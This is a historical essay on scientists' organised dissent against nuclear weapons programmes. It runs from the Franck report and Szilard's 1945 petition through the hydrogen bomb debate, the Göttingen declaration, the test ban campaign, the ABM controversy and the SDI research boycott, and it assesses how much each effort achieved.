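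Victor Weisskopf, who had cabled Paris in 1939 to propose a halt to publication, stayed at Los Alamos. In a memoir that Bridger quotes, he recalls that he and others secretly hoped the technical difficulties would prove too great to overcome, but their misgivings faded as the daily work absorbed them. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, he writes, "the thought of quitting did not even cross my mind." Rotblat had asked colleagues for their reasons, and most often they said they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the Pacific or feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most had no moral scruples.

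Weisskopf's recollection is the more discouraging of the two for anyone who hopes to persuade weapons scientists to leave, because a physicist who never considers leaving has no reason to look at the facts again. One who stays to save soldiers' lives may change his mind if the facts change.

### The Franck report and Szilard's petition

Organised dissent began at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which had built the first reactor. CERN Courier explains that the laboratory had largely solved its main problems, so its staff had time to discuss what would happen after the war. On 2 June 1945 the laboratory's leader, Arthur Compton, briefed the staff on the Interim Committee, which was advising Secretary of War Henry Stimson about the bomb. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the briefing prompted a burst of activity, including a report from a committee under the physicist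 James Franck.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes et al., 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its nuclear monopoly for more than a few years, because foreign scientists already knew the basic facts. The country was also an easy target because its industry and population were concentrated in a few large cities. The report concluded that an international agreement would protect the country best, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries less willing to trust an American proposal for one.

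The Franck Report recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Afterwards the United States might still use the bomb on Japan, if the United Nations and the American public approved. If international control looked unlikely, the report favored postponing even the demonstration, since every month of delay would lengthen the American lead. It predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

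The Interim Committee's own scientific panel consisted of Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. On 16 June, in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) rejected the idea, writing that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. The panel was addressing whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, which was what Stimson most needed to know. Franck's committee had said little about that and had focused on how to prevent an arms race.

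Szilard then appealed directly to President Truman. His draft of 3 July, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb in the current phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. He softened the request to win more support. The final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 colleagues signed this version.

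Staff at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee signed their own version of the petition, which asked for a demonstration of the bomb before it was used. One of them, the chemist and later microbiologist Howard Gest, searched the National Archives more than forty years later. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counted about 152 signatures on three versions, including at least 67 from Oak Ridge. The total might have been higher, but the army stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge because, it said, the text revealed that a usable bomb was near.

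Nobody circulated Szilard's petition at Los Alamos. Edward Teller had a copy, but Oppenheimer talked him out of circulating it, and Teller later said he was ashamed to have given way. Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin, who found evidence that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer all along, so Teller may have come to regret the decision only later.

The petition's route to the President was slow:

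- On 19 July Szilard, whose colleagues had pressed him to use official channels, gave the papers to Compton.
- On 25 July Colonel Kenneth Nichols sent them on to Groves. The same day the War Department ordered the air force to drop the first bomb as soon as weather allowed after about 3 August.
- On 1 August Groves's office delivered them to Stimson's office, where an assistant put them in a secret file.
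- On 6 August the United States bombed Hiroshima.

In a May 1946 memorandum, a War Department officer explained that forwarding the papers would have served "no useful purpose". He wrote that the authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had been free to express their views through the panel.

Nichols had also told Groves that the papers generally supported the existing plans. He relied on a poll of Chicago scientists in which 15% wanted whatever use would end the war fastest and 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender. He added the two figures and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb. *U.S. News and World Report* later added the same 46% to the 26% who preferred a demonstration in America, and reported that 72% wanted a demonstration first. The phrase "military demonstration in Japan" was vague enough to allow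 either reading.

Prompt delivery would probably have changed nothing. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, had already told Truman in person that the United States could win without an invasion. Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. Szilard said in 1960 that he had not expected to change events but had wanted the scientists to go on record.

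The signatories also had little leverage. None threatened to stop work, and by July the army needed little more from Chicago for the first bombs. The people it could not yet replace were at Los Alamos, where the petition did not circulate.

Some signers suffered for signing the petition. Officials drew up lists that marked each Chicago signer as "Important" or "Not Important" and often gave the date the signer had left the project. The historian Gene Dannen, who published the petition and identified its signers, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, in *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), reports that few signers continued in weapons work after the war. Many could not get security clearance and others still objected to the work, so the weapons laboratories lost some of the people most likely to question it.

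### Lobbying for civilian control

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public, and they had more success in Congress. Bridger lists three aims they pursued during and after the war: to avoid using the bomb on a city, to share information with the Allies, and to put atomic energy under international civilian control. Only the last had any success, and only within the United States.

In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have allowed serving officers to run a new atomic agency. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists, and lobbied against it. In 1946 Congress instead passed a bill that created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Almost none of the legislators understood the subject, and the scientists were nearly the only people outside the army who could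 explain it. The law also gave scientists a permanent advisory role. *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) quotes the clause that set up a committee of nine to advise the commission on scientific and technical matters.

After the programme passed to civilian control, the commission still spent most of its effort on bombs, and the American stockpile grew from a handful at the end of 1945 to about 170 at the end of 1949.

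International control failed altogether. Four Oak Ridge scientists asked 154 leaders in science, culture and politics about forming a world government, and Inkstick reports that more than 100 replied. But the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international inspection, and the United States would not give up its bombs before inspection was in place.

A few scientists left weapons-relevant work instead. Szilard took up biology. Norbert Wiener, who had declined to join the Manhattan Project, refused after the war to share one of his wartime papers with an aircraft company researcher who wanted it for work on guided missiles. In his reply, which the *Atlantic Monthly* published in January 1947, he said he would publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of militarists. He also pointed out that the government owned the paper and could supply a copy, so his refusal hardly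 hindered the missile builders, although it became a well-known example for later critics of military research. Bridger notes that most physicists and chemists did not follow him.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 led Teller, Lawrence and several members of Congress to call for a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. In the Super, an atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released far more energy than an atomic bomb alone. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its advisory committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to begin an all-out effort to build it. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October.

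No member of the General Advisory Committee (1949) would endorse a high-priority effort to build the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. The committee's report gave technical reasons first. The Super would almost certainly need tritium, a form of hydrogen that is rarer than deuterium and ignites more easily. Reactors make tritium with neutrons that could otherwise make plutonium. A plutonium atom weighs about 80 times as much as a tritium atom, so each gram of tritium would mean making about 80 fewer grams of plutonium. Only a full-scale test could show whether a design worked. Even so, the committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years.

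Its moral objection rested on the size of the explosion. A designer could keep adding cheap deuterium, so the bomb's power had no natural upper limit. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, estimated that a weapon 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as existing bombs would devastate 20 to 100 times the area. The area grows more slowly than the energy because the radius of destruction grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so a thousandfold increase in energy multiplies the radius by ten and the area by a hundred. A bomb of that size would destroy any military target along with the whole city around it, and the six warned that it "might become a weapon of genocide".

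These six wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" but proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a foreign test from a distance and could answer any violation with its atomic bombs.

The advisers objected to one weapon, not to weapons work in general. In the same report they urged the commission to study how to produce more bomb material and to step up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. They hoped that having more of the other weapons would make the one they opposed unnecessary.

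The commissioners were divided and passed the question to Truman, writing that the commission could not finally resolve it. Their report is printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*. The secret debate then became public. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* describes a long article in the *New York Times* on 18 January 1950 and a statement of support from the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee eleven days later.

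The scientists' advice led to three months of discussion, but on 31 January Truman announced in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that he had told the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb". His letter to the commission's chairman that day, in the *Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Department of Defense.

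In October 1949 Edward Teller asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, to return full-time to work on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe was tempted but declined after long talks with Victor Weisskopf about what a war with such weapons would be like. In February 1950 he and eleven other physicists urged the United States to promise never to use a hydrogen bomb first.

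Bethe changed his position after the Korean War began that June. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked certain to work, and Bethe spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos helping to turn it into a device. He later said he had hoped to prove the bomb impossible. The new design ended that hope, and he expected Soviet physicists to find it too. Oppenheimer's committee also dropped its resistance when it saw the design in June 1951.

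Bethe's absence probably did not delay the bomb much. Ulam's calculations in 1950 showed that Teller's original design would not ignite, and the programme then needed a new idea more than extra physicists. Bethe might conceivably have had that idea sooner, but Teller and Ulam found it within fifteen months of Truman's announcement. On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device, named Mike. America Comes Alive's *January 31, 1950, Truman announces support for hydrogen bomb* gives its yield as 10.4 megatons, roughly 700 times the Hiroshima bomb's.

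### Would someone else have built it?

Teller and Wigner thought abstaining was futile. Wigner believed that people always build great weapons soon after seeing that they are possible. Teller added that if somebody was going to build the hydrogen bomb, it had better be the United States, and that scientists had a duty to find out what nature allowed. "I am afraid of ignorance," he said in an interview that Bridger cites. Bethe replied to the same interviewer that he would have been happy to remain ignorant. Ulam held that it could not be immoral to calculate. He was calculating whether the hydrogen bomb would work, so this defence suits him less well than it suits a mathematician who cannot foresee how others will apply his theorem.

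The Soviet record supports Teller on one point. Andrei Sakharov joined a Soviet hydrogen bomb group in 1948, well before Truman's decision. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that burned some fusion fuel in 1953 and one comparable in design to the American weapon in 1955. Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and continued the work.

Even so, the United States may not have needed to build the hydrogen bomb first. Most of the advisers argued that a large stock of atomic bombs would deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb attack as well as an American hydrogen bomb would. Two weeks after the Mike test, the United States tested a fission bomb of about 500 kilotons, more than thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and enough to wreck the centre of any city.

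Teller's argument is also weaker against the proposal from Fermi and Rabi than against a one-sided renunciation. If nobody could trust a hydrogen bomb without a full-scale test, and other countries could detect such a test, then an agreement not to test would have held back every country's programme. The United States never offered one, though Stalin might well have refused it or cheated.

The advice later damaged Oppenheimer, who was most closely associated with it. At a security hearing in 1954, government counsel pressed him on whether he had opposed only a crash programme. He conceded that the statement he had signed "opposed the program" itself, according to the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. The commission withdrew his clearance that June. It had other grounds, including his past Communist associations and his lies to security officers, but scientists could see that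 confidential advice against a weapon might later count against them.

### The Göttingen declaration

West German physicists refused to build nuclear weapons before anyone had asked them to. In April 1957 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer, who wanted nuclear arms for his new army, described tactical atomic weapons as merely a development of artillery (quoted in Kuoppamäki, 2007, *50 Years of Anti-Nuke*). On 12 April eighteen leading physicists and chemists answered in the *Göttingen Declaration* (1957) that a tactical bomb was as destructive as a normal atomic bomb.

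*Scientists unite for peace. The Göttingen Manifesto against nuclear weapons*, published by the Max Planck Society, lists Otto Hahn, who had co-discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg among the signatories. According to the University of Göttingen, the manifesto's main author was Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had told the German army in 1940 that a reactor could produce a new explosive. The eighteen signatories urged West Germany to give up nuclear weapons of every kind. They declared that none of them would help make, test or use such weapons, and they strongly supported civilian nuclear power.

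Lorenz, in a dissertation on the eighteen, describes them as acting together but for different reasons, and examines their declaration partly as public relations for nuclear physics. Several signatories had worked on the wartime uranium project and now wanted public money for reactors. A clear break with weapons could help them distance themselves from that project and secure the money, although they may still have meant what they promised.

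Three decades later, the journalist Steve Nadis wrote in Science for the People's *Science and the Military* that the eighteen had refused to join a government atomic bomb project and that their protest "completely killed the program". If he was right, the declaration would be the clearest case of scientists stopping a weapon by refusing to build it.

But West Germany had no nuclear weapons project in 1957 for the eighteen signatories to refuse to work on. In October 1954 Adenauer had promised not to manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on West German soil, as part of the agreements that let the country rearm and join NATO. When five of the signatories met him on 17 April 1957, the two sides issued a statement that the government would still not produce nuclear weapons and therefore had no reason to ask physicists to help develop them.

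Adenauer's promise left him free to buy nuclear weapons, accept them from an ally or help build them abroad. The declaration did not deter his defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, from reaching a secret understanding with France and Italy in November 1957, seven months later, to develop nuclear weapons jointly. Charles de Gaulle ended the arrangement for France's own reasons after he returned to power in June 1958.

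The eighteen did not get the nuclear-free country they had asked for either. American nuclear weapons had been in West Germany since about 1955. Adenauer's party won an outright majority in the September 1957 election, and in March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with modern weapons, including aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. American troops kept custody of the warheads. The plan required no German nuclear physicists, so the eighteen could not hinder it by refusing to work on it.

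The declaration may still have made it harder for West Germany to consider building its own bomb. The signatories included most of the country's best-known nuclear physicists, and a government that broke the 1954 promise would have had to start work without them. The declaration also helped to inspire the mass campaign of 1958 against nuclear arms. Even so, the 1954 promise and the American alliance are enough to explain why West Germany never built a bomb. Nadis was wrong to credit the scientists with ending a bomb programme, because West Germany did not have one.

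### Pauling's petition and the test ban

The campaign against nuclear testing had wider support because tests affected people everywhere. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Rain brought down strontium-90, a radioactive product of fission, which passed from grass into milk and then into children's bones.

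Linus Pauling, an American chemist and Nobel laureate, began a petition in May 1957. The signatories warned that every nuclear test exposed people to more radiation and would harm future generations, and they called for an international agreement to stop testing. More than 9,000 scientists had signed by January 1958, when Pauling took the petition to the United Nations, and the total later passed 11,000, from 49 countries. Teller debated Pauling on television that February and argued that the danger from fallout was tiny compared with everyday risks. They disagreed partly over whether to measure the danger by each person's risk or by total deaths, since a very small extra risk to each person can still mean thousands of deaths across the world's population.

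Pauling used scientists' authority on radiation to change public opinion, without asking anyone to stop working. He irritated the government enough that a Senate subcommittee summoned him in 1960 and demanded the names of the people who had collected signatures. He refused to give them, fearing reprisals, and the senators did not press the matter.

Other scientists worked from inside the government. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, President Eisenhower brought leading scientists into the White House as advisers. Bridger describes how Bethe and Rabi used these posts to push Eisenhower towards a test ban. In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva and agreed that a worldwide network of about 170 land stations could detect most violations of a ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn and did not resume until the Soviet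 Union broke the moratorium in September 1961.

Detection then became the main technical dispute. Aircraft and ground stations could pick up debris from an explosion in the air, but an underground test looked much like a small earthquake. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a bomb in a large enough cavity would shake the ground about 300 times less than usual, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like a one-kiloton explosion. Bethe checked the theory, found it sound and presented it to Soviet delegates in Geneva, although it weakened the case for the ban he wanted.

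Western governments therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 President Kennedy's negotiators were asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three. They never agreed on a number. Instead, the three governments agreed that August to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect cheating without inspectors. The scientists' work on detection thus influenced both whether there was a treaty and what it covered.

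The Senate approved the 1963 test ban treaty by 80 votes to 19, over Teller's objections. Bridger credits Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, with a key role in winning ratification. To gain the support of the military chiefs, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests and continued funding for the weapons laboratories.

Congressman George Brown, quoted in Science for the People, later called the scientists' opposition to atmospheric tests a major uprising that led to the treaty. Drago and Salio, however, find in *Overview of Physicists' Public Declarations against Nuclear Weapons* that physicists' declarations had limited success, and that the most effective campaigners were the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Pauling, a chemist.

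Scientists were one of several causes of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and both countries had just finished large series of atmospheric tests. But without scientists to measure strontium-90, the public would have known much less about it, and officials could not have judged which tests they could detect. Scientists probably had more influence on the treaty than on the outcome of any of their earlier attempts, although they might have achieved much less without the fear that followed the missile crisis.

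The treaty moved testing underground but did not reduce it. The three signatories had exploded about 590 nuclear devices by the end of 1963, or about 31 a year since 1945. From 1964 until their last tests in the early 1990s, they exploded about 1,200 more, or about 41 a year, all underground. Some 680 of these were American, 490 Soviet and 22 British. Weapons designers used the tests to develop new generations of warheads, including small ones that let a single missile attack several cities.

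The signatories did stop atmospheric testing, and fallout declined. France and China had not signed and kept testing in the air, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but they ran far fewer tests than the signatories had. Earlier tests had nearly doubled the amount of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere, and atmospheric levels fell steadily from the mid-1960s.

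## Missile defence: expert testimony and the Star Wars boycott

Many of the physicists who had pressed for the test ban were still advising the government in 1967, when President Johnson decided to build a defence against nuclear missiles. Most doubted it would work and told Congress and the public so, but they went on doing military research. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a far more ambitious defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and some of the same people made much the same technical case against it. This time thousands of their colleagues also refused SDI funding.

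### How cheap decoys defeat an interceptor

Johnson's system, Sentinel, used two kinds of antiballistic missile (ABM), each with a nuclear warhead. The long-range Spartan would meet incoming warheads in space, hundreds of miles away, so about a dozen sites could cover the whole country. The short-range Sprint would intercept any that got through, in their last seconds of flight. Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, presented Sentinel as protection against a small Chinese attack but admitted there were only "marginal grounds" for it. Time's *The ABM* (1969) repeated a joke that Sentinel was a defence against American Republicans, and judged that Johnson had acted at least as much for domestic political reasons.

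In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had designed the Mike hydrogen device, explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could defeat such a system cheaply. Space has no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a metal-coated balloon weighing a few pounds follows the same path as a warhead weighing hundreds. Radar cannot easily tell them apart, especially if the attacker hides the warhead in a balloon too. The attacker can also scatter chaff, fine metal strips that produce a cloud of radar echoes. The balloons fall behind only when they enter the atmosphere. By then it is too late to use Spartan, and Sprint can protect only the area around its launcher.

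Suppose ten missiles each release one warhead and 30 balloons, so the defender sees 310 similar objects. With 100 interceptors that never miss, the defender destroys about a third of the objects, and on average about seven of the ten warheads get through. Spartan's explosion was large enough to destroy several objects at once, but an attacker could space them further apart. Balloons cost far less than interceptors, so even a much richer defender would fall behind. Garwin and Bethe also warned that a defence could start a new arms race, because a country that feared losing its ability to retaliate would build more missiles.

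The engineers who designed the system were already planning for chaff, decoys and radar jamming by the early 1960s, according to *NIKE-X System*, a history of its development at Bell Laboratories. Garwin and Bethe contributed by explaining the problem in public, in terms a senator could follow. Not all the government's experts agreed with them. The Defense Science Board's *Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966) was meant to cover only technical questions, but the task force members added that they saw a need to deploy a system, partly because the Soviet Union was already defending its own cities.

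### The Senate vote and the 1972 treaty

The army planned to put Sentinel sites near large cities, and in 1968 people in the suburbs of Boston, Chicago and Seattle began to protest against having nuclear missiles nearby. Physicists from Argonne National Laboratory helped organise the protests near Chicago. On 14 March 1969 President Nixon moved sites away from the suburbs, decided to build the first two at existing US missile fields, and renamed the system Safeguard. The Federation of American Scientists (1969) opposed the new plan within a week.

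Nixon's change weakened the argument about decoys. A concrete missile silo can survive an explosion that would flatten a city, so the defender can wait for the atmosphere to strip away the decoy balloons before firing Sprint. Bethe had told a Senate subcommittee earlier that month that he accepted using Sprint to protect silos, and Time reported that he called the system's components "well designed". Critics of Safeguard therefore turned to its radars. The interceptors could not find their targets without radar, and a radar was much easier to destroy than a silo.

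At the American Physical Society's annual meeting in 1969, 76% of the 1,216 physicists who voted in a poll opposed Safeguard. An antiwar group of scientists ran the poll and voting was voluntary, so the figure probably overstates opposition across the profession. The testimony in Congress carried more weight. By 1970, as Bridger records, James Killian, George Kistiakowsky, Jerome Wiesner and Donald Hornig had all testified against Safeguard. They were the only people who had served as presidential science adviser before Nixon took office.

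In 1968 only about a third of the Senate had voted to hold back Sentinel. On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment that would have barred all spending on Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew added his vote against it. A milder amendment, which would have allowed research but not deployment, lost 51 to 49.

Bridger writes that the scientists' unity and technical arguments "ultimately swayed Congress to oppose the program" and prepared the way for a treaty. Her first claim is too strong, because Congress funded Safeguard every year until the treaty, though in 1970 it refused to let the system expand beyond the missile fields. The scientists probably won over some of the senators who changed sides between 1968 and 1969, but the suburbs had also protested, the Vietnam War had made senators suspicious of the Pentagon, and Democrats no longer had to defend a system proposed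 by their own president.

The scientists were also less united than Bridger suggests. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, complained that several opponents of Safeguard had miscalculated how many American missiles would survive a Soviet attack. In 1971 a committee of the Operations Research Society of America largely agreed with him. The error gave supporters of Safeguard a reason to distrust the experts who opposed it, though it did not affect the argument about decoys.

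In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors at each. They cut this to one site each in 1974. Nixon had told Congress that he needed Safeguard to bargain with, and a victory for the scientists in 1969 would have left him with less to trade. But the vote was so close that he knew Congress was unlikely to pay for all twelve sites he had planned, so he gave up little by signing. The scientists probably made the treaty easier for Nixon to accept, while American construction did more to make the Soviet leaders want it. In 1967 those leaders had rejected an American proposal to limit defences, and Andrei Sakharov had failed to change their minds.

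The army completed one Safeguard site, near Grand Forks in North Dakota. It became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the next day the House of Representatives voted to close it. The programme had cost about $6 billion. By then Soviet missiles carried several warheads each, and the site's 100 interceptors could do little against them. The Soviet Union kept its own defence around Moscow.

### Nixon's break with his advisers

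Garwin's opposition was awkward for the White House because he sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, which had grown in influence after Sputnik. In January 1969 Hornig drafted a letter for Johnson to sign, thanking Garwin as an "unsung hero" because most of his government work was too secret to praise in public. In 1970 Garwin testified against a supersonic airliner that Nixon supported, and revealed that the committee had reviewed the project and disagreed with the President.

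Killian, who had testified against Safeguard after leaving office, thought serving advisers should resign if they could not support the President's policies. He wrote that he respected Garwin's conclusions, but added, "I still cannot defend this act". Nixon's own science adviser, Lee DuBridge, told Congress that he considered himself "a soldier". If every adviser had followed that rule, the experts who had studied a project most closely would have testified to Congress only when they agreed with the President.

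Nixon also punished other critics. He withdrew an offer to make Franklin Long, a chemist who opposed the ABM, head of the National Science Foundation. After scientists protested, he offered Long the job again, but Long turned it down. In 1973 Nixon abolished the advisory committee and the White House science office. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, whom Bridger cites, thought frustration with advisers like Garwin was partly responsible.

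The scientists therefore lost their place in the White House by testifying, although it was worth much less by then. DuBridge had little influence, and a former deputy in the science office recalled that Nixon's staff sent back reports that did not include the option the President wanted. Wiesner said that abolishing the system "simply recognizes the situation as it has existed". Congress created a new science office in 1976, but it was weaker than the old one.

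Bridger connects this weakness with Ronald Reagan's decision to announce SDI in 1983. The White House Science Council had no say in the decision, while Edward Teller, who had been promoting missile defence to Reagan since the late 1960s, had easy access to the administration. John Bardeen, who had won two Nobel Prizes in physics, resigned from the council soon afterwards because he saw no point in being an adviser if he wasn't consulted on such a question. A stronger committee might have warned Reagan that the plan was unrealistic, but he wanted a missile defence for moral and political reasons, and Nixon had shown how easily a president could ignore such warnings.

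### Reagan's plan and the search for academic support

On 23 March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". SDI's planners hoped to avoid the decoy problem by destroying Soviet missiles in their first few minutes of flight, before they released their warheads and balloons. That meant putting lasers, particle beams or interceptors in space, or bouncing ground-based laser beams off orbiting mirrors.

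In *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* (1984), Bethe, Garwin and colleagues argued that the system was unlikely ever to protect the whole country and would expand the arms race. A satellite in low orbit spends most of its time over other parts of the world, so the United States would need many satellites to keep a few within range of Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union could respond with rockets that burned out faster, more missiles, or mines placed in orbit beside the satellites. Physics Today's *SDI* reported in January 1987 that officials expected to need up to 2,000 space shuttle flights to launch the system. NASA hoped to reach 16 flights a year at most, and at that rate 2,000 flights would have taken 125 years.

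SDI set aside 3% of its budget for an office that paid for research at universities and small companies. Its director, the astrophysicist James Ionson, briefed 240 academics from 124 institutions in March 1985, and the office soon received about 3,000 inquiries from researchers. Ionson told academics that their participation would give SDI "prestige and credibility" and encourage Congress to be more generous, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. Charles reported in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* (May 1988) that Ionson dismissed as "absolute garbage" the idea that he had set up the programme partly to win support on campuses.

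Paul Gray, the president of MIT, took the remark about prestige seriously. In June 1985 he told graduating students that officials were trying to turn research contracts into an endorsement of SDI, and said, "This university will not be so used." MIT still let its professors accept SDI money. The Cornell physicist David Mermin told Physics Today that each application for funds would convey an endorsement to Congress that no disclaimer could cancel.

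### The pledge

The boycott began in the summer of 1985 with two pledges, which the organisers soon merged. David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, wrote one at Cornell, and the physicists John Kogut and Michael Weissman wrote the other at the University of Illinois. The American Physical Society has published extracts from the faculty version, in which the signatories called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They said individual researchers who took part would lend their institutions' names to a dubious programme just as it sought more support in Congress. They hoped to persuade the public and Congress to reject it.

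The pledge could therefore work by depriving SDI of skilled people, which would show up in laboratories, or of scientific respectability, which would show up in Congress. Its text emphasised respectability.

The boycott pledge spread quickly among physicists. Physics Today reported that 53 of the 73 faculty members in the Illinois physics department had signed by the end of September 1985. At Princeton, 42 of 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics and 25 of 42 mathematicians signed, according to a Reuter report, *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*. By May 1986 the organisers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students. By late 1987 just over 7,000 Americans had signed, including 57% of the faculty in the 20 highest-rated physics departments. More than nine-tenths of the American signatures came in the drive's first year. Vera Kistiakowsky, who had circulated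 the pledge in MIT's physics department, saw little value in continuing because she did not want to harass people who had already said no.

About 5,000 more scientists signed the pledge in other countries, more than half of them in Japan. A British version, whose signatories promised not to "apply for or accept support" from the American programme, began to circulate in May 1986. By early November, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in 30 university departments had signed, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*. British institutions had nevertheless received £25.7 million in SDI contracts by then, including £8 million for government laboratories, where the pledge had not circulated.

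### Who took the money

SDI had little trouble finding researchers. At Cornell, where the boycott began, the director of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth to a quarter of his faculty were interested in SDI contracts. One Cornell engineer, J. R. Shealy, used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals, which had little obvious connection with missile defence. Robert Krinsky, writing in Science for the People, found that SDI's payments to universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, then fell to $101 million in 1987, in constant 1982 dollars.

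By 1988, according to Physics Today's *Ionson and Mense Leave SDIO*, Ionson's office was spending $108 million a year on about 550 contracts, half of them at universities. The contracts supported some 2,200 scientists, engineers and graduate students. The office's budget was a fixed share of SDI's, so it depended on how much money Congress voted for SDI, not on how many professors would accept funding.

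Other physicists depended on SDI funding, willingly or not. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported in June 1986 that SDI and the Pentagon were paying for a growing share of physics research even as more physicists signed petitions. Brookhaven, a national laboratory that did not design weapons, had started two SDI projects worth $15.5 million.

Ionson's original orders were to recruit the country's most brilliant minds. When many refused, he said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". That may be true of routine measurements, but is less likely to be true of the new ideas that SDI also needed. But the people SDI could least easily replace worked mainly at weapons laboratories and aerospace companies. Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, explained that for them a pledge not to work on SDI was "the same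 as saying you want to quit your job". He and his colleagues instead wrote an open letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. More than 2,100 current and former employees of government and industrial laboratories signed it.

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, was one of a few insiders who quit. In 1985 he resigned from an SDI advisory panel that paid him $1,000 a day, arguing that nobody could trust the software needed to run the defence. Programmers find most errors in a large program by using it under real conditions, then correct them. The first real test of SDI would be a nuclear war, against tactics that the programmers could only guess at, and it would be over before they could correct anything. The rest of the panel replied that the software was feasible if designers let each part of the system fight more independently. Parnas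 admitted that his own refusal would not stop SDI, which continued with other advisers, but he thought it would collapse if everyone who shared his doubts refused to work on it.

Peter Hagelstein was harder to replace because his calculations had given the Livermore weapons laboratory its design for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Teller had promoted the device to Reagan. The Scientist's *So They Say* explained that the work was hard for a brilliant scientist to resist because the physics was difficult and the defensive purpose eased the conscience. Hagelstein left Livermore in 1986, but his colleagues already had his ideas and continued testing the laser for several years. Leaving before he made the calculations might have stopped the project.

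### What physicists thought in 1986

Because a petition does not show what non-signers think, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, hired a polling firm to telephone 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's membership. The physicists opposed deploying SDI by 62% to 23% but favoured laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. They were almost evenly divided on testing, with 49% against and 43% in favour.

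Most physicists therefore shared the signatories' view of the weapon but not necessarily their objection to the research. A physicist could consistently support a small research programme and refuse money from one that officials were using to promote deployment. Even so, the signatories went further than the profession as a whole.

The poll also suggests that the opposition was not simply hostility to Reagan or to weapons. Of those polled, 47% approved of his overall performance, and more supported the Trident submarine and the Stealth bomber than opposed them. Their main doubt was technical, with 83% believing that the Soviet Union could develop effective countermeasures. The American public was more hopeful. In a newspaper and television poll in November 1985, 58% thought such a system could work.

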